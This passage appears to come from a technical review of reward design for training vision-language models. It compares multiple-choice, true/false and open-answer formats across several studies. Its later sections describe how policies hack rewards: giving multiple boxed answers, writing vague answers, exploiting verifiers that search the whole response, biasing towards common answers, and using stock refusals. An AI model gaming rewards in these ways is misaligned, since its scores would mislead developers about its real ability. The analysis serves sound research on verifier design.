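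For **keyword answers**, the language model lists the acceptable variants, and a further step adds missing ones, such as "three" for "3". That step also rejects answers of more than three words, because their wording varies too much. In training, the verifier should compare the whole marked answer with the list. If it only searched for "BMW" anywhere in the response, "BMW or Mercedes" would also earn the reward.

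The original question about the car also had a fifth option, that the image doesn't show the content. Deleting that option is harmless only if the image shows who made the car.

Rewording a question so that it has only one correct answer can also reveal part of that answer. A question in ReVeL's instructions asks which statement about a molecule's shape is true, and the correct option is that both carbon atoms and both oxygen atoms lie in the same plane. The rewritten question asks how those four atoms are arranged, and the accepted answers are "same plane" and "planar". The policy therefore no longer has to work out which atoms matter.

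The Goya question, which takes an **open answer**, has the same weakness. The phrase "professional position" completes the unfinished sentence but also rules out two of the original distractors, political exile and studying in Rome. Court painter was Goya's best-known post, so a policy might answer correctly without using the image.

### How many questions a rule can check

Liu and colleagues rewrote four benchmarks. Two have not come up before in connection with ReVeL: EMMA, from which they used the physics and chemistry questions, and MME-RealWorld, which has high-resolution images of everyday scenes. The table gives the share of questions in each type after rewriting:

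| Benchmark | Numeric | Keyword | True/false | Open answer, with a judge | Checkable by rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMMA | 39.0% | 6.6% | 50.3% | 4.1% | 95.9% |
| MMMU | 31.3% | 33.5% | 18.2% | 17.0% | 83.0% |
| MME-RealWorld | 3.3% | 55.7% | 12.6% | 28.4% | 71.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 39.7% | 19.6% | 19.9% | 20.8% | 79.2% |

Liu and colleagues summarize the last column as 70% to 96%, but that range includes true/false questions, which still show the policy every option. If we count only questions with number or keyword answers, the shares are 46% for EMMA, 65% for MMMU, and 59% for the other two. EMMA's total is high partly because they used true/false judgments for questions about chemical structures, to avoid relying on a judge that might misread chemical notation.

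Rewriting still makes many more questions usable without options. On MMMU, 81.8% of the rewritten questions have no options, compared with the 44.1% that were usable after plain deletion. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting can introduce errors into the questions, but they don't report how often.

They did measure how accurately ReVeL marks responses. They took 600 responses from three models, GPT-4.1-mini and two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, and compared ReVeL's mixture of rules and judging with a language-model judge used for everything:

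| Measure | Judge for everything | ReVeL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, all benchmarks | 97.3% | 98.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted, all benchmarks | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Correct decisions, MMMU | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| Correct answers accepted, MMMU | 100% | 93.2% |

The overall difference is about seven responses, so it could be due to chance. The lower rate of false positives matters more for training, because a policy can learn to exploit false positives. But on MMMU, ReVeL did slightly worse than the judge because it rejected more correct answers.

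Most of the remaining mistakes come from answers that can be written in many ways. If the reference is the range "1.30 ~ 40.45", a policy might write "1.30 to 40.45", "between 1.30 and 40.45", or the same range in typesetting code. Liu and colleagues call this a fundamental limit of rule-based matching, but a converter could avoid this case by asking for the lower and upper ends as two numbers separated by a comma, which ReVeL's numeric format already allows.

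### Why true/false lists are a weak substitute

When a single-answer multiple-choice question is converted into a list of true/false statements, exactly one statement is true. A policy that learns this pattern in training can mark one statement true and the rest false. With five statements, this gives it a 20% chance of guessing right, compared with about 3% if it guessed randomly among all 32 possible lists. It can also still compare the options and eliminate weak ones, as it could in the original question.

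Existing models tend to make a different mistake by marking more than one statement true. Among the lists that each model got wrong, Liu and colleagues found this mistake in 63% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 72% for GPT-5 and 86% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. They attribute it to a bias towards "true" that appears when models judge statements separately instead of comparing them.

These percentages are weaker evidence of a bias than they look. Most of the statements are false, so even an unbiased model would mostly err by marking false statements true. If a model misjudged 5% of true statements and 5% of false ones, about 73% of its wrong lists would have more than one "true" with four statements per list, and about 88% would with ten. The observed figures are in a similar range.

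Some of the extra "true" marks may be right. When a question asks which option *best* describes a painting, a weaker description can also be true when judged on its own. The stored list marks it false, so the policy loses the reward for correctly marking it true.

Chandak and colleagues tested a stricter version of multiple choice on text-only mathematics problems. The model judged each option true or false in a separate prompt, and got credit only if it accepted the correct one and rejected all the others. Its accuracy was about 50%, close to the 52% it scored when it wrote its own answers, but the two methods often disagreed about which questions it had got right. The researchers measured how well each method agreed with rule-based marking of the model's own answers, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The true/false version scored 0.43, ordinary multiple choice scored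 0.26, and a language model that compared free answers with the reference scored 0.97.

Anyone who needs true/false lists could at least vary the number of true statements, as *GeoChallenge* does with its conclusions. Each original question supplies only one true option, so this requires new statements that someone has checked.

### How far accuracy falls without options

When vision-language models had to write their own answers to AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams, their average score was 40.53%, compared with 77.56% when they were given options. *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* (Joshi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports this result for 27 models with about 1 to 10 billion parameters, as part of the work on DatBench, an evaluation suite that the company DatologyAI released in January 2026. The model that scored highest with options lost nearly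 35 points, only slightly less than the average loss of 37.

Joshi and colleagues removed options only where they thought the question would survive. They kept three benchmarks as multiple choice:

- **LogicVista** has puzzles in which each option is a picture that might come next in a sequence, so a model can't reasonably write the answer.
- **MMBench** has many questions whose options show what kind of answer to give.
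- **MME-RealWorld** has the same problem, and it also asks for counts in very crowded scenes. The options test whether a model can tell tens of objects from hundreds, and an exact count would depend on details that nobody can see clearly.

For questions that need their options, such as "Which of the following…", they used circular evaluation.

Liu and colleagues did convert MME-RealWorld, and kept the options for only 12.6% of its questions. The decisions differ partly because Joshi and colleagues were deleting options, while ReVeL can also rewrite the question to include information lost with the options. Rewriting doesn't make a crowd easier to count, so for crowd-counting questions a converter could ask for a rough size, such as tens or hundreds, or allow a wide tolerance.

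### Lost guessing or unclear questions

Random guessing explains only about 15 of the 37 points that the average model loses on AI2D when the options are removed. If the model knew 40.53% of the answers and guessed among four options on the rest, it would score about 55% with options. The other 22 points must come from elimination, from recognizing answers that the model couldn't produce, from unclear questions, or from errors in marking.

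A language model, Qwen3-30B, compared the meaning of each answer with the reference, so overly strict string matching didn't cause the fall. Deleting the options and then using exact matching would probably cause a larger one. But the judge doesn't help with unclear questions. If a stem has two good answers and the dataset stores only one, a judge that follows the reference will reject the other.

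Joshi and colleagues later removed 4.2% of AI2D as ambiguous, mislabeled or too blurry. Even if every model had failed all of those questions, excluding them would raise the average score without options by less than two points. But they only checked for faults in questions that all 27 models got wrong, so an unclear question would have stayed in if any model happened to give the expected answer.

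Rosenthal and colleagues provide better evidence that the questions matter. They removed the options from three datasets and tested the same seven models on each. Accuracy fell by 29 to 57 points on A-OKVQA, but by no more than 12 on V* for any model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B dropped from 87% to 30% on A-OKVQA and from 77% to 65% on V*. Because the same model lost nearly five times as much on one dataset as on the other, losing the chance to guess is probably not the main cause. V* questions about the color of a named object leave little doubt about the expected answer, which probably explains much of the difference. The size of the falls is uncertain, since Rosenthal and colleagues didn't systematically check the language model that marked the answers.

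LLaVA-1.5 scored 39% on V* without options and averaged 38% with options labelled by capital letters, so removing the options made almost no difference. The improvement looks larger against the model's 31% average over 48 option layouts, but that average includes layouts it handled badly.

Liu and colleagues' results also suggest that better wording recovers some of the loss. They tested untrained models on the questions that had passed their deletion filter, and separately on the benchmarks as rewritten by ReVeL. The table shows how many points each model lost relative to its multiple-choice score:

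| Model and benchmark | Loss after deletion | Loss after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, MMMU | 34.8 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MMMU | 30.2 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, MMLU-Pro | 18.4 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MMLU-Pro | 25.8 | 10.1 |

Rewriting cut the loss by a third to three-fifths. This reduction doesn't show exactly how much of the loss came from unclear wording, because the two columns cover different questions and the rewritten sets include true/false lists with the options still visible. The lists of accepted keywords may also have reduced the loss.

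Removing the options lowers scores substantially even when people have confirmed that the questions are clear. Chandak and colleagues checked all 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond, a text-only set of difficult science questions, and kept the 126 that were specific and had one correct answer. Models scored more than 20 points lower on these without options, and the best reached about 60%. Guessing among four options on the other 40% would add only 10 points, so the models must also have been using the options to eliminate or recognize answers.

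The difference between removing rewards for guesses and making a question unclear matters more in training. The conversion is meant to stop rewarding guesses, but an unclear question also penalizes good answers. Suppose a converter deletes the options from "What is on the road?" and stores "a horse" as the answer. A rollout that answers "a load of hay" describes the picture correctly but gets no reward, so the update teaches the policy only which answer the dataset stored.

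## Training on multiple-choice versus open answers

Removing the options takes time and loses some good questions, so it is only worth doing if it produces a better model. Developers can test this directly by training copies of one model on the same questions, with and without options, and comparing them. Liu and colleagues did this with images and concluded that developers should convert the questions to open answers. Guo and colleagues did it with text-only medical questions and concluded that developers should keep the options and write better distractors. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what the two groups tested.

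### ReVeL's training runs

Liu and colleagues used ReVeL to rewrite about 5,000 multiple-choice questions from ViRL. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 7B with GRPO, using eight rollouts per question and up to ten passes through the data. One run used the original questions and rewarded the correct letter, and another used the rewritten questions. Two more runs added ViRL's existing open-answer questions.

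Each model then took EMMA, MMMU, MME-RealWorld and the text-only MMLU-Pro, both with the original options and as rewritten by ReVeL. These are the averages:

| Training data | 3B, multiple choice | 3B, open answers | 7B, multiple choice | 7B, open answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6 | 21.3 | 43.7 | 28.5 |
| Original multiple choice | 40.5 | 19.7 | 47.8 | 24.7 |
| Original multiple choice and ViRL's open questions | 41.8 | 21.8 | 47.8 | 29.5 |
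| Rewritten questions | 40.7 | 28.0 | 46.8 | 34.0 |
| Rewritten questions and ViRL's open questions | 40.9 | 27.2 | 46.5 | 33.0 |

Training on multiple-choice questions raised both models' multiple-choice scores by about four points but lowered their open-answer scores. Training on the rewritten questions raised the multiple-choice scores almost as much and also raised the open-answer scores. The paper's headline gain of about six points is relative to no training. Relative to multiple-choice training, the gain is 8.3 points for the smaller model and 9.3 for the larger one.

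Mixing formats undid the damage from multiple-choice training. When Liu and colleagues added ViRL's open questions to the multiple-choice ones, the 7B model's open-answer score rose by 4.8 points and its multiple-choice score stayed the same. They don't state how many questions they added, so some of the improvement may come from having more data. Adding the same open questions to the rewritten questions lowered the open-answer scores by about a point, but this could be due to chance.

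The 7B model trained on rewritten questions also beat three public models of the same size on open answers. R1-OneVision scored 23.1, Mixed-R1 28.6 and VL-Rethinker 29.6. Those models differ in data and training recipes as well as format, so the runs in the table are much better evidence of the effect of format.

### Practice with the answer layout

The same method produced the training questions and the open-answer tests, so a model trained on rewritten questions has practised the answer formats used in the tests, such as two numbers separated by a comma or a list of true/false judgments. Some of its gain could come from this practice.

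EMMA is the clearest case of a gain that guessing could partly explain. Training on rewritten questions raised the 3B model's EMMA score from 5.7 to 18.6. About half of the benchmark's rewritten questions are true/false lists, and if each list has four or five statements, marking one statement true at random would earn 10 to 13 points on the whole benchmark. A large part of the increase may therefore have little to do with physics or chemistry.

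Even without EMMA, training on rewritten questions still beats multiple-choice training by 5.9 points for the 3B model and 9.7 points for the 7B. The other three benchmarks also contain true/false lists, but these make up only 13% to 20% of their questions.

Liu and colleagues also tested the multiple-choice runs on questions that had passed their filter and simply lost their options. These questions have no true/false lists, and the damage from multiple-choice training was mostly smaller:

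| Model and benchmark | Change on rewritten questions | Change after deleting options |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, MMMU | −1.3 | −0.2 |
| 7B, MMMU | −6.6 | −4.3 |
| 3B, MMLU-Pro | −1.6 | −0.7 |
| 7B, MMLU-Pro | −6.6 | −0.6 |

On MMLU-Pro, the 7B model lost 6.6 points on the version that requires specific layouts and almost nothing on the version with ordinary open questions. The two versions contain different questions, but a gap this large suggests that multiple-choice training mainly made this model worse at producing the required layouts. Layout can't explain all of the losses, because the model also lost 4.3 points on MMMU with ordinary open questions. The claim that multiple-choice training harms open answers depends heavily on that MMMU result, since the other three changes in the last column are under a point.

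An open-answer benchmark written by someone else would be a better test. Liu and colleagues used one, VisualSimpleQA, to study how existing models exploit answer options, but they don't report their own trained models' scores on it.

They also rewrote about 15,000 questions from Mixed-R1, bringing the total to the 20,000 given in the abstract. Training on these gave average open-answer scores of 29.0 for the 3B model and 32.4 for the 7B, close to the results from 5,000 ViRL questions. There is no matching multiple-choice run, so the two formats can be compared only for training on the 5,000 ViRL questions.

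### The medical experiments

According to *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, by Guo and colleagues, the developers of Kimi k1.5 and Seed1.5-VL had already discarded multiple-choice questions or converted them to an open format, to avoid rewarding lucky guesses. (The paper calls the second model Seed-Thinking-v1.5 but cites the Seed1.5-VL report.) The paper also reports that the developers of Nemotron-CrossThink, a text-only project, converted only the suitable questions and removed those that depended on their options. Other groups, including the developers of the medical model AlphaMed, trained directly on the original multiple-choice questions.

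Guo and colleagues, who prefer to keep the distractors, tested three kinds of conversion on about 10,000 four-option questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions:

- **Direct:** delete the options from every question.
- **Filtered:** remove the questions that need their options, then delete the options from the rest.
- **Rewritten:** have a language model turn each question into a short-answer or fill-in-the-blank question and keep all the clinical details.

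They compared these with the original options and with the improved distractors from their own curation method. The scores are averages over five medical tests:

| Training data | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4 | 48.6 |
| Original options | 40.9 | 49.5 |
| Direct conversion | 40.8 | 50.5 |
| Filtered conversion | 40.9 | 50.9 |
| Rewritten questions | 40.4 | 50.5 |
| Improved distractors | 42.6 | 51.9 |

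Conversion did not help Qwen2-7B. For Llama-3.1-8B, all three conversions beat the original options by 1.0 to 1.5 points. Improved distractors gave the best average for both models.

Some of these differences are too small to interpret. Guo and colleagues trained with improved distractors three times, and the averages had a standard deviation of about 0.24 points, but they didn't repeat the conversion runs. If those vary by a similar amount, the half-point spread between original and converted questions for Qwen2-7B could easily be chance, while the gains for Llama-3.1-8B are probably real.

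Their baseline for training on the original options is also in doubt. Over three runs, they report averages of 39.3 and 48.6, which match the untrained models' scores and are lower than the single runs in the table. Either they entered the untrained models' scores by mistake, or training on the original options doesn't help on average. If it doesn't help, conversion would look better than the original options for both models.

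The verifier may also have limited the benefit of the converted questions. One MedQA answer is "Harsh, loud, holosystolic murmur at the lower left sternal border." A policy can easily pick this from four options, but it is unlikely to write the same words without seeing them. If a verifier rejected good paraphrases, the policy would miss useful reward on converted questions for a reason unrelated to guessing.

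### Do models do best in the format they trained on?

Four of the five medical tests are multiple choice, and ReVeL's open-answer tests have the same layouts as its training data. The results may therefore disagree because each group found an advantage for the format it tested.

Guo and colleagues have direct evidence that format matters, from an experiment on the number of options. They took 9,417 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro and used 8,004 for training and the rest for testing. They kept each question's stem and correct answer, and made versions with two, four, six, eight and ten options by choosing distractors at random. They then trained a model on each version and tested it on all five. The two extremes show the pattern:

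| Model | Train on 2, test on 2 | Train on 10, test on 2 | Train on 2, test on 10 | Train on 10, test on 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3 | 77.0 | 52.4 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 77.6 | 68.7 | 46.7 | 50.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.1 | 83.8 | 62.9 | 67.9 |

Each model did better when the number of options in training matched the test. Llama-3.1-8B did best with matching numbers on all five tests, and Qwen2-7B did so on three. The larger Qwen2.5-14B shows the same pattern when comparing the fewest and most options. Training on two options barely improved its score on ten-option questions, which was 62.6 before training.

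Training on ten options rewards fewer lucky guesses than training on two, which could by itself explain the ten-option results. But if fewer lucky guesses were all that mattered, training on ten options should also have led to higher scores on the two-option test. Instead, Qwen2-7B scored 8.9 points lower on that test after training on ten options than after training on two.

Part of the effect comes from a learned preference for certain answer letters. Guo and colleagues tested the models on ten-option questions in which each letter was correct equally often. After training on two-option questions, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B chose A and B too often. After training on ten-option questions, they spread their choices almost evenly. A model that favors A and B will lose points on a ten-option test however well it knows the subject.

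They also expanded the two-option training questions back to ten, using distractors the model had written itself. On ten-option questions, Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 52.4 to 56.1 and Qwen2-7B's from 46.7 to 50.7. Distractors from much larger models gave about the same result, which suggests that the number of options mattered more than any knowledge in the new ones. Again, though, the expansion also made guesses less likely to be correct.

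A developer who doesn't know how many options a model's questions will have can train it on questions with different numbers of options. Training on equal shares of all five versions gave Llama-3.1-8B an average of 66.0 across the tests, compared with 66.1 for the best single version. For Qwen2-7B, the averages were 58.8 and 59.2.

### Where format matching fails

Training with options mostly doesn't give better results on multiple-choice tests, although it should if models simply did best in the format they trained on. In ReVeL's experiments, the 7B model scored one point higher after training on the original questions than on the rewritten ones, while the 3B model scored 0.2 points lower. On the four multiple-choice tests in the medical experiments, Qwen2-7B averaged 33.0 after training with the original options and between 32.7 and 33.0 with the conversions. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 42.4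 with the original options and between 43.4 and 44.0 with the conversions.

MedQA is the clearest counterexample. Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.1 on MedQA's multiple-choice test after training on the dataset's multiple-choice questions, and 65.2 after training on the same questions with the options deleted.

On multiple-choice tests, the two groups largely agree that removing the original options makes little difference or helps slightly. The large gap in ReVeL's results appears only on open answers, which the medical experiments hardly test. Only one of their five tests, PubMedQA, has no options, and its answers are "yes", "no" or "maybe", so a model can choose among them without being able to recall the name of a disease.

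The PubMedQA results don't clearly support format matching either. Qwen2-7B scored 72.5 after training with the original options, 71.2 to 72.9 after conversion, and 74.0 with improved distractors. Llama-3.1-8B did slightly better after conversion (78.3 to 78.8) than with the original options (77.8) or improved distractors (77.6). Guo and colleagues attribute this to Llama-3.1-8B's sensitivity to format, but its untrained score was 78.0, so none of these runs changed its score by more than 0.8 points.

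The results of both papers best fit a pattern in which training on open answers transfers well to multiple-choice questions, but transfer in the other direction is weaker. This is plausible because a policy that can work out the answer "hay" only has to find it among the options, whereas a policy that has learned to compare four listed materials can't use that skill when there is no list.

Liu and colleagues did not train with improved distractors, and Guo and colleagues did not test truly open answers, so neither paper shows how better distractors affect open answers. Better distractors might reduce the harm to open answers, or they might only make a model better at choosing among options. We can't tell from the medical results which would happen with images.

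### Other studies of format

A study of audio models supports the view that gains from multiple-choice training can be narrow. In *What Does LALM Post-training Learn?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 10,446 multiple-choice questions to train two models that take sound and text as input. The gains largely disappeared when they removed the options and had a language model judge the answers.

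Their figures also show that a model can improve considerably just by learning to answer in the expected form. Before training, Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct gave an answer outside the list of options on 17.2% of the questions in MMAU, an audio benchmark. GRPO reduced this to 7.6% and raised accuracy from 45.2% to 60.0%. Of that 14.8-point gain, 9.6 points correspond to fewer answers outside the list, and only 5.2 to fewer wrong choices from it. A model that learns ReVeL's layouts could improve in the same way.

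The closest thing to a second controlled comparison on images uses aerial and satellite pictures. Existing questions about such pictures mostly ask for a yes or no or a simple count, and Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Asking like Socrates*, considered them too easy to guess. They combined 10 to 15 questions about one picture into a single multiple-choice question. Each option is a question with an answer, such as "How many ships are in the image? 3", and some of the answers are false. The policy must select every true option, and its accuracy reward is the share of options it classifies correctly.

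They trained one model on these combined questions and another on the original ones, then tested both on RSVQA, a benchmark of short-answer questions about such pictures:

| Training questions | Average accuracy | Accuracy of the majority answer | At least one of five correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, short answers | 74.7 | 76.9 | 90.9 |
| Combined, multiple choice | 75.2 | 78.3 | 92.5 |

The model trained on multiple-choice questions did slightly better on open questions, the opposite of what we would expect if matching the training format to the test format helped. But the average gap is under half a point, and the two runs differ in more than format. A combined question covers at least ten facts about the picture, and its reward gives partial credit. These differences probably explain why the reward rose more smoothly in training, since an average over ten or more judgments varies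 less than a single right-or-wrong judgment. Shao and colleagues call the multiple-choice version essential for stable training, but the benchmark scores show only a small benefit.

The comparison also shows that the effect of changing the format depends on the original questions. A yes/no question is easier to guess than a four-option one, so adding options here made correct guesses rarer. Liu and colleagues started with multiple-choice questions and removed a source of lucky guesses. In both cases, the version that was harder to guess did at least as well as the easier one.

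True/false questions can also teach something that carries over to other formats. Zhang, Niu and Li (2026), in *MetaphorStar*, trained vision-language models to interpret images with a hidden meaning, such as a wilted plant on an office desk. They used GRPO on only 984 true/false questions about 100 images. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Training | True/false | Multiple choice | Open answers, judge's score |
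|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 46% | 2.34 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 42% | 28% | 3.34 |
| GRPO | 70% | 74% | 3.22 |

The true/false test has 492 statements about 50 images. The starting score of 28% is far below the 50% that guessing would earn on single statements, so a model presumably gets credit for an image only if it judges every statement about it correctly. If so, the rise to 70% is more impressive than it first looks, though the test is small.

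Training with GRPO on true/false questions improved performance on both multiple-choice and open-answer questions, which seems to conflict with ReVeL's finding that training on options harms open answers. One difference is that Zhang and colleagues' prompt told the model to describe the image and analyze its meaning before answering, so it practised much of what an open answer requires. The judge's scores also need caution. Supervised fine-tuning scored highest of the three on open answers but lowest on multiple choice, and Zhang and colleagues think the judge mistook long, sometimes contradictory answers for deep ones. The model trained with GRPO wrote more concise answers, so length probably doesn't explain its gain.

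They argue that true/false questions are the best format for this training because each image supports many statements with definite answers. Their experiments don't test this claim, since no run trained on multiple-choice or open questions.

Options do the least harm when their text gives no clue to the answer. In a matching task from *VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026), one picture has a marked point and options A to D are points in a second picture, so a model can't eliminate any of them by reading. The paper found that fine-tuning on such tasks taught models to compare the pictures directly instead of first naming what they saw. It didn't compare answer formats, but the result fits the view that the content of the options matters more than their presence.

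Some developers train on both formats and use a stricter reward for multiple-choice questions to guard against guessing. *EVA* (2026) describes a model that searches a video for useful frames before it answers. On an open question, the reward measures how many words and phrases the answer shares with the reference. On a multiple-choice question, the policy earns the reward only if it picks the correct option and a second model, given just the frames that the policy retrieved last, picks it too. If both guessed independently among four options, they would both be right only one time in 16. However, the second model is a copy of the model that the policy started from, so the two may well tend to guess the same options.

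## Format rewards and other ways reward rises without accuracy

If the policy solves the parallel-line problem but leaves its answer, 126, in the middle of a paragraph, a verifier that reads only the box returns 0. Many developers therefore add a format reward, which the policy earns by laying out its response as required. This reward makes answers easier to extract, but the policy can earn it even when its answer is wrong.

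### What a well-formed wrong answer earns

In Vero, Sarch and colleagues give accuracy a weight of 0.8 and format a weight of 0.2. (A separate penalty applies to responses near the length limit.) A response gets a format score of 1 if its reasoning and answer are in the right tags and, for short answers, it has exactly one box. With no box or several boxes the score is 0.5, and without the tags it is 0. For the parallel-line problem, a verifier that reads only the box would give these rewards:

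| Response | Accuracy | Format | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 in one box | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 54 in one box | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 126 in the answer section, but no box | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 126 with no tags or box | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The boxed wrong answer earns more than either of the correct answers that the verifier can't find.

What matters for training is how these rewards compare within a group. Vero's algorithm is a variant of GRPO that calculates advantages in the same way. If all eight rollouts follow the layout, they all get the same 0.2, which disappears when the program subtracts the mean. The format reward has an effect only when some rollouts follow the layout and others don't:

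| Group of eight | Right | Wrong, good layout | Wrong, no tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 wrong, all with good layout | – | 0 | – |
| 8 wrong, 2 of them without tags | – | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 2 right, 6 wrong, all with good layout | +1.73 | −0.58 | – |
| 2 right, 6 wrong, 2 of them without tags | +1.69 | −0.39 | −0.91 |

With an accuracy reward alone, a group of eight wrong answers produces no gradient. If a format reward is added and two of the answers lack the tags, the other six get positive advantages, and the update reinforces their wrong reasoning along with their format.

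When every answer in a group is wrong, giving format a smaller weight doesn't help, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* (2026) weights accuracy at 0.9 and format at 0.1 to keep the incentive for format small, but in such a group a format weight of 0.1 gives almost exactly the same advantages as 0.2. A developer who wants to skip groups with no correct answers should therefore filter on the accuracy score, since the total rewards within those groups may still differ.

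### Whether the format reward is needed

Models that already follow the required format gain little from a format reward. *Video-ToC* (2026), which trains a model to reason about videos, compared runs with and without one. All responses in both runs had the correct format, and scores on three benchmarks differed by at most 0.3 points. The accuracy reward already enforces the format to some extent, because a correct answer outside the answer tags may earn nothing. *STVG-R1* (2026) reports nearly identical training curves with and without a format reward, and notes that its starting model, Qwen2.5-VL, already handles the required tags.

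A format reward can make more difference when a model doesn't yet present its answers well. In *SVQA-R1* (2025), training on a format reward alone raised the success rate on a set of questions about spatial quantities by over 12%. The paper suggests that a clearer structure helped the model reach a final answer more reliably. On a second dataset, the same training raised BLEU-1, which counts words shared with the reference, from 10% to 52%, while accuracy as judged by a language model improved only moderately. A reward for meaning raised the judged accuracy from 45% to 60% but lowered BLEU-1 to 0, so choosing between the rewards by BLEU-1 would have favored the format reward despite its smaller gain in accuracy.

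A format reward alone can also sharply reduce accuracy. *In open RLVR improvement depends on the instrument*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a small text-only experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and 100 school mathematics problems. Under a format-only reward, the share of well-formed responses rose from 44% to 100%, mostly within 20 steps, while accuracy fell from 23% to 2.5%. With weights of 0.7 for accuracy and 0.3 for format, well-formed responses rose from 39% to 84% and accuracy from 26% to 33%. Each result comes from one run with a small test set, so the seven-point gain may be partly chance, but the drop under the format-only reward is too large to dismiss as chance.

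### Reward and accuracy on charts

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-2B on questions about charts with a format-only reward. The model's reward rose 4.7-fold, while its accuracy rose only 1.1-fold. The gain in accuracy divided by the gain in reward was 0.172 for the format-only reward and between 0.724 and 0.769 for rewards that took the answer into account.

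The fold changes exaggerate the contrast, because a reward that starts at 0.2 can rise 4.7-fold to 0.94, while accuracy that starts at 60% can't double. Comparing the gains is fairer, though a reward that includes the answer will track accuracy more closely almost by definition. Yao and colleagues also don't define the chart format reward in their list of reward functions, so it is unclear what the policy learned to produce. Still, accuracy barely moved while the reward climbed, so a developer who watched only the reward would have badly misjudged the run.

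They then asked whether it helps to reward the policy for mentioning what is in the image. They measured the reward hacking rate, which is the share of responses that Qwen3-VL-235B, a large vision-language model, classified as reward hacking. Most of their experiments were about safety, where the model should answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. A typical hack was to refuse a harmless question with a stock phrase.

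In the safety experiments, a program checked the visual evidence by keywords. Each image had a list of things visible in it, and the response earned a bonus of

$$e = 1.5\sqrt{\frac{\text{listed items that the response mentions}}{\text{all listed items}}}$$

If the list for the photograph of the horse were "horse", "hay", "people" and "road", a response of only those four words would get the full 1.5, whatever the question. A second term penalized words that appeared in neither the list nor the reference answer, but this response would contain no such words.

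On charts, Qwen3-VL-235B looked at the image during training and judged whether the response's claims fitted it. The two checks had opposite effects on the 2-billion-parameter model:

| Task and check | Hacking rate without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Safety questions, keywords | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| Chart questions, model with the image | 10.0% | 8.5% |

Yao and colleagues conclude that including visual evidence in the reward helps only if the verifier is reliable. The evidence that the keyword check does harm is fairly convincing, because the hacking rate rose by 2.2 to 3.4 points at all four model sizes tested. The benefit of the model-based check is less certain, because the two checks were used on different tasks, which may explain part of the contrast. The model that judged the evidence during training also counted the failures afterwards, so the policy may have learned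 to satisfy that particular model.

### Several answers and vague answers

A policy can earn undeserved reward by giving more than one answer, just as it can by guessing among options or rating its own captions highly. Suppose a response puts 54 in one box and 126 in another, and one of them is correct. In Vero, the second box lowers the format score to 0.5, which reduces the total reward by 0.1. If the verifier accepted a match in either box, the response would still earn 0.9.

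Let *p* be the chance that the policy's first candidate is right and *q* the chance that the second is. The expected rewards would be

$$\text{one box: } 0.2 + 0.8p \qquad\qquad \text{two boxes: } 0.1 + 0.8(p+q)$$

A second box would therefore increase the expected reward whenever *q* is above 12.5%. Sarch and colleagues don't explain which box their verifier grades when there are several, so adding one may not work in Vero. But the calculation shows that a small format penalty isn't enough to stop a model from trying to gain reward this way.

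Developers have closed this loophole in different ways. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* allows only one marked answer in each training example. The xVerify instructions quoted in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tell the verifier to compare the final answer with the reference if later answers correct earlier ones. *Can Vision-Language Models Reason about AI Edits in Images?* (2026) is stricter and gives badly formatted responses no accuracy reward. Under that rule, if the format check allowed only one boxed answer, a response with two would earn no accuracy reward.

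A verifier that searches the whole response for the correct number is even easier to exploit, because the policy doesn't have to produce extra boxed answers. In the LessWrong experiment, a verifier of this kind accepted 192 of 500 responses from the small text-only model, but 57 of those had the correct number only in the working, not as the final answer.

Vague answers are harder to catch with a format check. In the GLM developers' pilot runs, some judges accepted the answer "A correct number between 0 and 10". That answer fits in a single box, so it would get the full format score, as would "4 or 5". A rule that accepts only a single number rejects both, but for a question such as "What kind of bird is this?", the judge needs an instruction to reject answers broader than the reference, such as "a seabird" for "seagull".

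A judge can be accurate on ordinary responses and still accept such answers. The text-only verifier in Huang and colleagues' training run accepted a single brace, yet it scored 97.9% when *Which Loopholes Get Found?* tested it on 1,000 responses, half of them correct.

### The commonest answer

A policy can also earn reward by learning which answers are common. Suppose "yes" is the reference answer to 60% of a dataset's yes/no questions, and the policy can't tell the answer from the image. On average, 60 of every 100 questions push it towards "yes" and 40 push it equally hard towards "no", so training gradually makes "yes" more likely. If the policy starts by guessing "yes" and "no" equally often, its accuracy rises from 50% to 60% without any improvement in its visual perception.

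GRPO makes it hard to undo a policy's tendency to answer "yes" to every question. Once all eight rollouts answer "yes" every time, each group is either all correct or all wrong, so the questions whose answer is "no" produce no gradient that could correct the policy.

Counting questions have the same weakness, because small numbers are much more common than large ones. A policy that answers "2" whenever it can't count the objects will sometimes be right, and the verifier rewards these guesses the same as real counts. Sarch and colleagues excluded binary questions but kept four counting datasets with integer answers, which supply about 37,000 of Vero-600K's samples.

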